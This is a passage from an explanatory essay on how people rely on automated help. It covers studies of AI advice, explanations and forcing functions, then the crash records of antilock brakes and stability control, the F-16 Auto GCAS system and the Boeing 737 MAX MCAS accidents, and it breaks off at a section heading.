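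Participants' ratings of the forcing designs were more mixed than Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests in reporting that participants disliked them. Participants found these designs more complex, but on average their trust in the designs and their wish to use them often were not significantly lower. Only people who enjoy mental effort rated forcing significantly lower for trust and preference, although they gained the most from it. They may have resented having to wait or click when they would have thought about the problem anyway.

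Designers therefore can't judge forcing by whether users like it, but a tool doesn't improve people's decisions if they stop using it. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told the magazine that doctors or lawyers may accept extra steps when the stakes are high, while consumers usually abandon a system that requires them.

### Explanations can persuade without informing

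Many researchers hoped explanations would achieve the same result with less trouble, because people who could read the AI's reasons would notice bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

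On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert wrote them.

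The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may then have relied on it less.

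They also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, the explanation also gave reasons for the AI's second choice. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, as intended, but they still had to find better answers themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Fluent explanations from language models don't seem to protect people from wrong advice either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, both groups made more mistakes than people who saw no suggestion, whether the AI gave a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. With a bare label, tutors still made mistakes 66% of the time despite their expertise, compared with 75.5% for members of the public.

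### Three things people might think about

Advice not to overthink could refer to thinking about the problem itself, the cases where a machine tends to fail, or whether machines deserve trust in general. The evidence that thinking helps is weakest for the last of these. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and 15.3% of the time without it. They gave the advice little weight even without the warning, so it couldn't have reduced their reliance on the advice much. It might have had more effect on people who trusted ChatGPT more.

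Longer general training doesn't make people immune to bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower than the others. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

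Learning about an AI's specific weaknesses looks more useful, and it may also save thought later. In the traffic-light task, people who had lessons were more accurate and faster than people who had none, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. Some of the extra speed probably came from practice, since people who practised without learning the rules took 6.8 seconds. But the result fits the idea that people who know in advance when to use a machine don't have to decide each time.

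The meal experiment showed that thinking about the problem itself helps people notice when the advice is wrong. A study of chatbot users suggests the same. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4 for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who accepted less of the misinformation took care to understand the task first, while those who accepted more tended to skip this step and copy whole paragraphs. People chose their own way of working, so other differences between them might explain the result.

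What people have to think about also matters. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that questions prompting users to reason about a language model's answer can help them spot flawed claims. Some questions seem to help little, though. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

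People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than those who answered no questions. Participants still rated the questions about changes as more helpful. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the group that looked for assumptions was less accurate than the group without questions. That analysis also reversed the order of difficulty of the tasks, so it may contain a coding error. Either way, the experiment doesn't establish that asking forcing questions is better than asking none.

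No experiment here compared a general warning, lessons on the AI's weak spots and forced thought about each case on the same task. The evidence therefore supports distinguishing general caution from attention to particular cases, but it can't show which kind of attention is better. Much of the research also routinely has people think about the problem before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically answer first. Outside the laboratory, an AI's answer often appears before the user has formed a view, so these studies may underestimate how readily people accept it.

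Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A group at Harvard has since built a system that adjusts how much it intervenes based on how heavily each user relies on the AI. The AI's known weak spots could also trigger forcing. For example, the traffic-light system could show its answer at once for most pictures, but ask the driver to answer first when a picture belonged to a group on which it often failed. This would spare people the extra effort in cases where it mostly leads them to reject good advice.

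## Antilock brakes, traction control and help that drivers do not notice

Teaching people about an AI's weak spots gives them more to think about, and so does an interface that makes them answer first. Antilock brakes, traction control and electronic stability control offer a test of the opposite approach. When a car starts to skid, the driver has no time to decide whether to rely on the machine, so these systems correct the skid automatically.

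Antilock brakes, which can make the pedal shake, have had almost no net effect on fatal crashes in the United States. Stability control, which often acts without the driver knowing, has cut them by about a fifth. The two systems do different physical work, which may explain the gap better than whether drivers notice the help, so these results don't establish that help works best when people don't notice it.

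### How the systems sense and correct a slide

A tyre grips best when it is rolling or close to it. Engineers measure how far a braked wheel is from rolling freely by its slip:

slip = (*car's speed* − *wheel's speed*) ÷ *car's speed*

The wheel's speed here means the speed of its tread. If the car is moving at 20 metres a second and the tread at 17, slip is 15%. A locked wheel has a slip of 100%. On most hard surfaces, brakes work best at a fairly low slip.

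Few drivers can keep their brakes near that point in an emergency, according to *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some brake too gently and take longer to stop, while others brake so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car goes straight on however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin.

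Antilock brakes keep each wheel just short of locking. A sensor tracks how fast the wheel turns. If the wheel is about to lock, the system releases the brake, lets the wheel roll again and reapplies the brake. This cycle repeats many times a second while the driver presses the pedal firmly. The driver may feel the pedal vibrate, push back or drop, and may hear clicking.

Traction control also uses wheel-speed sensors, but it detects the opposite problem, a wheel that the engine is turning too fast for the car's speed. It then brakes that wheel or cuts engine power. The driver may notice that the accelerator has less effect than usual, but doesn't have to do anything.

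Stability control compares the direction in which the driver is steering with what the car is doing. The US rule that made it compulsory, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), describes the steps. The system works out the driver's intended path from the speed and the angle of the steering wheel. Sensors measure the car's sideways acceleration and its yaw rate, which is how fast it rotates about a vertical axis. For a car that follows a steady curve without sliding, these have a fixed relation:

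*yaw rate* = *sideways acceleration* ÷ *speed*

In a left-hand bend taken at 20 metres a second, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car should rotate about 11 degrees a second. If the sensor registers 18, the rear is sliding outwards and the car is starting to spin. The system brakes the right front wheel, which turns the car back towards its intended path. If the car rotates too slowly for the way the driver is steering, the front is sliding and the car will run wide, so the system brakes the left rear wheel. In both cases it also cuts engine power, and it may brake other wheels to slow the car.

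Drivers couldn't brake each wheel separately, because they have one brake pedal for all four. Steering also loses much of its effect near the limit of grip, even for expert drivers. In terms of the delegation rule, the machine is far more likely to succeed than the driver, and a skid doesn't leave enough time for it to ask permission.

Stability control can't create grip, though, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, although it won't spin. The system also doesn't help a driver who falls asleep and drives gently off a straight road.

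### Antilock brakes on the test track and on the road

On test tracks, antilock brakes did nearly everything engineers had hoped. Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA's test drivers made 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel systems switched on, and the vehicle never swung out of line. With the systems off, it swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on a wet, slippery road sealant. Antilock brakes shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where a locked wheel helps slow the vehicle by pushing up a heap of stones in front of it.

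The first crash data were disappointing. A 1994 NHTSA analysis compared cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes with the same models from the first two years with them. It used fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads as a baseline, because the brakes seemed to make little difference there. The older cars had 431 fatal crashes in which they rolled over or hit a fixed object, and 1,021 fatal collisions on dry roads, a ratio of 0.42. The newer cars had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54. Fatal run-off-road crashes had therefore risen by 28% relative to the baseline. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a 28% rise.

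Kahane and Dang later analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007:

| Change in cars' fatal crashes with antilock brakes | 1989–93 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | +28% | +9% |
| Colliding with other vehicles on wet roads | −24% | −12% |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −27% | −13% |
| All fatal crashes | About zero | −1% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, the later wet-road figure also covers snow and ice and counts only vehicles at fault. But both periods show more cars running off the road, fewer collisions of other kinds, and almost no net change. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where antilock brakes act most often, fatal run-off-road crashes were still 34% more common in the later data.

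The brakes were better at preventing less serious crashes. Kahane and Dang estimate that they reduced crashes of all severities by 6% for cars and by 8% for light trucks and vans. On slippery roads, cars with antilock brakes caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles. The system was useful, but it saved far fewer lives than the track tests had suggested.

### Did drivers misread the pedal?

One suspected cause was that drivers lifted their foot when the pedal shook, or pumped it as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. To find out what drivers knew, NHTSA ran a telephone survey in early 1999. Interviewers completed 3,584 interviews, and Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, reported the answers:

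| What drivers said or knew | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Had heard of antilock brakes | 87% |
| Knew that they act only when the wheels begin to skid | 31% |
| Knew that a vibrating pedal is normal | 33.5% |
| Knew that clicking in hard braking means the system is working | 20% |
| Would press as hard as possible to stop quickly on a dry road | 28% |
| Would keep up or increase the pressure if the pedal vibrated | 42% |

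Nearly half of drivers (46%) thought a vibrating pedal meant something was wrong. Having antilock brakes helped only a little. Among drivers who said their car had them, 49% would have maintained or increased pressure on a vibrating pedal. Of those who said the pedal had startled them, 45% had taken their foot off it at some point.

These answers make it plausible that drivers misused the brakes, but they don't show that misuse caused the extra crashes. Some evidence suggests it did. In 1995, safety organisations began large campaigns that taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the rise in fatal run-off-road crashes was much smaller from then on. The rise was about as small for older cars as for newer ones, so better equipment probably doesn't explain the change. Kahane and Dang think drivers' growing knowledge and experience may have contributed.

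However, if drivers were lifting a foot off the brake, collisions with other vehicles on wet roads should also have become more common. They became less common. Misreading the pedal is therefore probably not the whole explanation, unless drivers made the mistake mainly when they were about to leave the road.

Drivers may also have steered too sharply, as some did in NHTSA's test-track and simulator experiments, though few of them left the road as a result. Sharp steering has little effect when the front wheels are locked, but with antilock brakes the car turns and may leave the road. Researchers also found no good evidence that antilock brakes made people drive faster. Mazzae and colleagues report that a roadside study found higher average speeds for cars with the system at each site, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The NHTSA report on observed speeds concluded that drivers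 weren't changing their behaviour in real traffic.

Kahane and Dang say the cause is still unknown. They suggest the system may be incomplete. Braking on a wet road uses up much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide that antilock brakes can't stop.

Antilock brakes only require the driver to keep pressing the pedal, even if it feels broken. The driver doesn't have to decide whether to use them. One sentence is enough to teach this, but the survey suggests that most people hadn't learned it.

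### The results for stability control

Stability control has a much better record. *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011) used crashes from 1997 to 2009 to compare vehicle models just before and just after the system became standard. The control group was low-speed crashes and others that stability control was unlikely to affect.

The system reduced involvement in fatal crashes by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks and vans. The effect was largest in crashes where loss of control matters most. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks and vans, and fatal impacts with fixed objects fell by nearly half for both. Across police-recorded crashes of all severities, the reductions were only 5% for cars, which wasn't statistically significant, and 7% for light trucks and vans.

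Other estimates also show that stability control reduces fatal crashes, though by different amounts. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found that it reduced them by 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks and vans. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that stability control cut fatal multiple-vehicle crashes by 20% and fatal single-vehicle crashes by 49%.

An experiment at the University of Iowa supports the crash data. In a driving simulator, 120 people faced a vehicle backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 runs with it. The benefit was about the same for men and women and across age groups. The researchers decided which drivers had the system, so the result can't be due to careful drivers choosing cars fitted with it.

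These results don't show that stability control succeeded because drivers failed to notice it. Stability control would probably have saved more lives than antilock brakes even if it had shaken the steering wheel every time it acted. Antilock brakes help a driver who is already braking, while stability control corrects the car's rotation whether or not the driver brakes, and so prevents many of the slides that take cars off the road.

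Stability control uses the antilock system's parts, so the two aren't really alternatives. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found that cars with both systems had 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with antilock brakes alone. Combining this with the 9% increase from antilock brakes gives 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70, which is 30% fewer such crashes than with neither system.

The figures also don't include a separate estimate for traction control. It shares parts with stability control, but its main purpose is to help a car accelerate and corner without spinning its wheels. The US rule requires stability control but lets manufacturers decide whether to include traction control. Traction control is a good example of help that requires nothing from the driver, but the evidence for lives saved comes from stability control.

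### What regulators found about lights and sounds

Drivers are sometimes aware of stability control. NHTSA examined 28 vehicles that had it, and all of them appeared to show on the instrument panel when it was acting, usually with a flashing symbol. Before making the system compulsory, the agency had to decide whether to require, allow or ban such signals.

It had tested them in a simulator with a wet road. Drivers who got a flashing light typically glanced at the instrument panel twice, while those who got a steady light or none glanced once. The extra glance didn't lead to significantly more lost control, road departures or collisions. A sound seemed worse, because drivers who heard one looked at the panel for longer and left the road about twice as often as the others. The difference in road departures was statistically significant for older drivers.

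NHTSA decided neither to require nor to ban signals telling drivers that the system is acting, but it discouraged the use of sound. It had no data suggesting that such signals made drivers safer. Toyota, which used both a light and a sound, argued that the sound had done harm only because drivers looked for a light to explain it. Consumers Union said its engineers had found signals useful as an early warning of slippery roads. NHTSA agreed that such a warning makes sense on a straight road, but not while a driver is trying to avoid a crash.

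The simulator study is a fairer test of whether noticing the help matters than the comparison with antilock brakes, because the drivers had the same system and only the signal differed. It suggests that a badly chosen signal can do harm, while a discreet one makes little difference. The evidence is limited, though. A safety group objected that part of the study relied on only 20 people, and NHTSA didn't think one simulator study was enough to justify a ban on sound.

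The rule does require a light that comes on when stability control has a fault, so drivers can find out that the help is missing even if they get no signal when it is working.

Manufacturers may also fit a switch that turns the system off, but the system must come back on the next time the driver starts the car. NHTSA allowed the switch partly because stability control can hinder drivers in deep snow. A driver trying to free a stuck car may spin the wheels on purpose, and the spinning can make the system register a high speed. The agency also feared that without a switch, some drivers would disable the system permanently.

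### Drivers who believe they have it

In a Canadian telephone survey of 1,017 people whose cars, from 2006 to 2008, had stability control, only 63% knew that their car had it, and 23% had never heard of it. Among drivers of other vehicles, 39% had heard of it. The system still corrects skids for drivers who don't know about it and so can't have decided to trust it.

Knowing about a safety device may even be harmful, because people sometimes respond by taking more risks. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. After ships got radar, for example, they travelled faster. In a survey of 2,000 Swedish car drivers, half of whom had stability control, people reported driving less carefully when they believed they had it than when they didn't. More than 35% wrongly believed that their car had the system, and any of them who took more risks as a result did so without its protection.

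In the Canadian survey, 23% of owners who knew about their stability control, or about one in seven of all owners surveyed, said they had noticed lasting changes in their driving since getting the car. Some of these changes may have been harmless, and people's descriptions of their own driving may not match what they do on the road.

Crash data partly avoid this problem because they include any crashes caused by drivers with stability control taking more risks. In Sivinski's figures, fatal crashes still fell by about a fifth. But many drivers in those years didn't know they had the system. Risk-taking could increase as more people learn about it, so the benefit could later shrink.

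Drivers still need to know what a fault light means, and those who overestimate stability control need to learn that it can't create grip. But drivers can benefit without first learning to trust the system, and teaching them how much it can do might encourage some to drive faster.

### Why this help can go unnoticed

The steering wheel gives stability control an unusually clear indication of what the driver wants, because in an emergency almost every driver wants the car to go where they are steering. The system's correction usually lasts only a moment. The driver keeps steering throughout and never has to work out who is in charge or take back control afterwards.

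In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank distinguished shared control from traded control. In shared control, a person and a computer work on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they work on it at different times, so the person hands the task over, supervises the machine and sometimes takes the task back. By this definition, stability control looks like shared control. Some later researchers use a narrower definition of shared control, in which each partner must be able to do the task alone. Stability control doesn't fit that definition, because no driver can brake a single wheel. The system adds this ability and leaves the driver's own task in place.

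Experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions, suggest why people may not feel that such help reduces their control. In a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square, which was hard because the dot responded after a delay. When the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way, participants did better and felt more in control, even though it had discarded many of their commands.

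Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that automation can also weaken the feeling of control. Their participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the automation did more, participants reported less control and showed less "intentional binding", the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they are.

The results are compatible if the effect depends on whether people keep acting towards their own goal. Wen's participants kept steering and got closer to the result they wanted, while Berberian's had less to do as the autopilot took over. But moving a dot on a screen is very different from controlling a skidding car, and neither experiment tested stability control.

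Wen's result also points to a risk that people will overrate their own skill if they feel responsible for a success that the computer made possible. A driver whom the computer helped through a tight bend may conclude that they judged the speed well. Nobody would notice the mistake until the driver borrowed an older car or met a bend where the tyres had no grip left.

Help that people don't notice also depends on the machine responding correctly to what they want. When traction control gets this wrong in deep snow, the error is a nuisance and the driver can switch the system off. It is far more dangerous when a faulty sensor makes a machine repeatedly push against its operator, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

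### Systems whose limits drivers must learn

Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping can't go unnoticed the way antilock brakes and traction control can. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to stay a set distance behind the vehicle in front, and lane keeping steers to hold the car in its lane. Both can run for an hour rather than a moment, and they do work that the driver would otherwise do. The driver must still watch the road and step in when the system can't handle a situation, such as when it fails to detect a stopped vehicle.

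Drivers can also notice and dislike what these systems do. Öztürk's *An investigation of how drivers' knowledge and use of advanced driver assistance systems varies between countries* reports a survey of 2,500 drivers of new cars in the UK, France, Germany, Spain and Poland about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, collision warnings and speed assistance. Almost a quarter of drivers never used the systems, and another quarter used them only sometimes. Reasons for switching them off included too many alerts and the way the systems adjusted speed, distance or lane position. Drivers can easily object to how much space a system leaves in front, but they are unlikely to object when one stops a spin.

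Öztürk found that drivers poorly understood the systems' limits, and particularly their own duty to keep monitoring the road. Experience doesn't seem to fix this. DeGuzman and Donmez, in *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared 102 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping with 262 people who had never used either. The owners knew the systems' limits no better, and were more likely to say the systems could handle a situation, whether or not that was true.

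One reason may be that drivers seldom encounter the limits. A driver can use adaptive cruise control for months without meeting a stationary car in the lane, and each trouble-free journey makes the system look more capable. Using the system can also lead drivers to pay less attention to the road. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a study of everyday driving in which people were five times as likely to browse on their phones when both systems were on.

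Telling drivers about the automation's limits doesn't always prevent a crash. In a test-track study by Victor and colleagues, drivers learned what the automation couldn't do and later approached a stationary inflatable car. Of these drivers, 28% saw it but didn't take over in time to avoid hitting it. In interviews, many of them said they had trusted or expected their own car to cope.

DeGuzman and Donmez think it is unrealistic to expect drivers to remember every limit. Their questionnaires had 51 items about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping. They suggest that training should instead stress that the systems can fail and that the driver remains responsible. Their data only partly support this. Among people who had never used the systems, those who knew more about what the systems could and couldn't do trusted them less, but among owners, knowledge and trust were unrelated.

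Some researchers would rather change the design of lane keeping so that the driver never hands over the steering. The wheel pushes gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver keeps hold of it and can push back. This should keep drivers attentive and let them feel when the machine is about to make a mistake. Critics reply that this design is only slightly better than driving unaided, and that emergency systems could do more for safety by acting only when a crash is close.

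## Two aircraft systems that act without being asked

Two aircraft systems intervene much more forcefully than lane keeping, which nudges a steering wheel that the driver can push back against. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, and it has saved at least 13 pilots by its manufacturer's count. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed two airliners' noses down after a sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died.

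Like traction control, both systems work without the operator switching them on or deciding to trust them. They differ in how their designers prepared for system errors and in what pilots could do about them.

### Why a warning comes too late

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. According to US Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

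Earlier systems warned the pilot and left the recovery to them. Warnings have greatly reduced such accidents in aviation as a whole, but a 2005–06 study found that they had not changed the accident rate for fighter and attack aircraft. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. False alarms also led pilots to turn the warnings off.

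Better warnings couldn't have solved the problem. Even a pilot who knows what is going on needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, but pilots find a recovery annoying if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work. A warning early enough to be useful would therefore come at least half a second too early for pilots' liking. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start within those last 1.5 seconds.

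The 1.5-second figure came from flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Defining it by time worked better because the same limit could apply to different aircraft, once the calculation allowed for how sharply each could turn.

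### How Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft

The system uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to find its position on a digital map of the terrain. It projects the flight path and extracts a profile of the ground that the aircraft could reach. It compares the two, using a model of how the aircraft would perform in a recovery. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

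The last moment to begin a recovery can come surprisingly high above the ground. An aircraft diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 750 metres during a steady 5g pull-up, assuming its wings are already level and its speed stays constant. It loses another 325 metres if it dives for 1.5 seconds first, so the system could start the recovery at about 1,075 metres, or 3,500 feet, without pilots considering it early. Popular Science reports that in two real cases involving unconscious pilots, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet.

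Errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery have to fit within the same 1.5 seconds. If the designers allowed for larger errors, the aircraft would pull up earlier and annoy its pilots, but if they allowed for too little error, it might hit the ground.

The designers required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not to impede the mission, and only then to avoid a collision. Avoiding collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes and everyone leaves it on, while another prevents every crash while it is on but annoys one pilot in ten into switching it off. If those pilots are as likely to crash as the rest, the second version prevents only 90%. The 98% is close to the real design target, which came from a review of past accidents.

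Pilots can also override a recovery. In the two cases Popular Science describes, the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

The latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same totals alongside plans for 2020, so the true numbers may be higher by now. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

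Any such count requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easiest when the pilot was unconscious, although even then people may not realise at the time that the system has acted. An instructor who watched a student's aircraft pull out of a dive told Air Combat Command that he couldn't tell at first whether the student or Auto GCAS had saved it. He found out after the flight from the recording of the cockpit display.

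### What made pilots trust it

Pilots didn't want a machine to take control from them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots to find out what changed their minds (*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. It had also proved reliable in tests, and its maneuver, a wings-level 5g pull-up, was what they had learned to do themselves.

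The fourth reason was a cue on the cockpit display. Two arrowheads move in from the sides as the aircraft nears the ground and meet when the recovery begins. Pilots liked being able to anticipate the recovery, but some worried that others would use the arrowheads to judge how low they could fly.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same group of pilots in more detail. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their trust had compared with the system's ability, at first and after they had experience with it. They tended to trust it too little at first and only slightly too little later. Most said they would accept a system that did the whole job and told them afterwards. The pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS were the most reluctant to give it that much authority.

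There were also signs of possible disuse and misuse. Several pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but didn't mention that it might help them too. Three of the 15 said it would change how people fly, and one was already more comfortable flying low. Researchers who study drivers worry about the same behavioural adaptation.

These were test pilots who had worked on the system, so they probably viewed it more favourably than most. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots who used the system in ordinary service. They found that pilots generally accepted and appropriately trusted it during the first year of the study, partly because it had saved lives. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware. The display cue again seemed capable of changing how they flew. One early rescue may have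 persuaded pilots more than any explanation did. According to Service to America Medals, the system saved a pilot within weeks of its installation, and this changed a lot of minds.

None of these studies compared pilots who had false alarms with otherwise similar pilots who didn't, so they can't show how much each false alarm reduces trust. But the pilots' account fits the history of the warning systems, which people turned off because of false alarms.

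### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is high, the engine housings add lift, which would make the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall, when the wings lose much of their lift. US certification rules require the column to become steadily harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. Boeing added MCAS to meet this requirement and make the MAX handle like its predecessor, which airline pilots already knew how to fly.

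MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It could act only when the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the nose measures it, but MCAS used only one vane on any given flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It needed a second trigger, based on the forces on the aircraft, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and no longer needed the second trigger, so a single faulty vane was enough to set it off.

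A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switches on the control wheel, which move the stabiliser electrically, but using them also reset the system. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A pilot who reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree command would be left with another half a degree of error per cycle. After five cycles, the stabiliser would be as far out of position as after one uncorrected command. Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s doing so stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser.

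### Lion Air Flight 610

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, mechanics had replaced the left vane with a second-hand one that a repair shop had set wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the crash in 2019.

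From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist and air traffic controllers kept calling. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

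Another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the night before with the same faulty vane. They had never heard of MCAS either. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them, and they eventually used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then flew on. But they didn't record the shaking column or the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning.

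### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

About a week after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin instructing pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself after a sensor fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made these instructions compulsory. The bulletin didn't name MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

On 10 March 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The captain's column began to shake, and MCAS later pushed the nose down. This time, the crew used the cutout switches. That stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, so the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air held the stabiliser in place. Flight data indicate that the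 crew reconnected the motor and that MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. In its 2022 final report, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. The NTSB also thought the airline hadn't prepared its pilots to follow the bulletin. The two positions are compatible, since no crew should have had to face this failure, but a better-prepared crew might have survived it.

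### The assumption about pilots

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to compensate for a faulty vane. The company assumed they would notice the stabiliser moving and respond within about four seconds with a procedure every 737 pilot had to memorise.

The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but hadn't reproduced the other effects of a faulty vane, such as the shaking column and the conflicting instruments. The test pilots therefore didn't have to diagnose several problems at once, as the airline crews did. On the airline flights, the stabiliser also stopped moving when the crews corrected it and then started again. This made the fault harder to recognise, because pilots usually practise a failure in which the stabiliser moves continuously.

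Earlier evidence suggested that four seconds might be too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to an investigation published in 2020 by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS took a little over nine seconds to move the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees. The Army had likewise expected Patriot crews to compensate for known classification errors without testing whether they could.

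### What regulators changed

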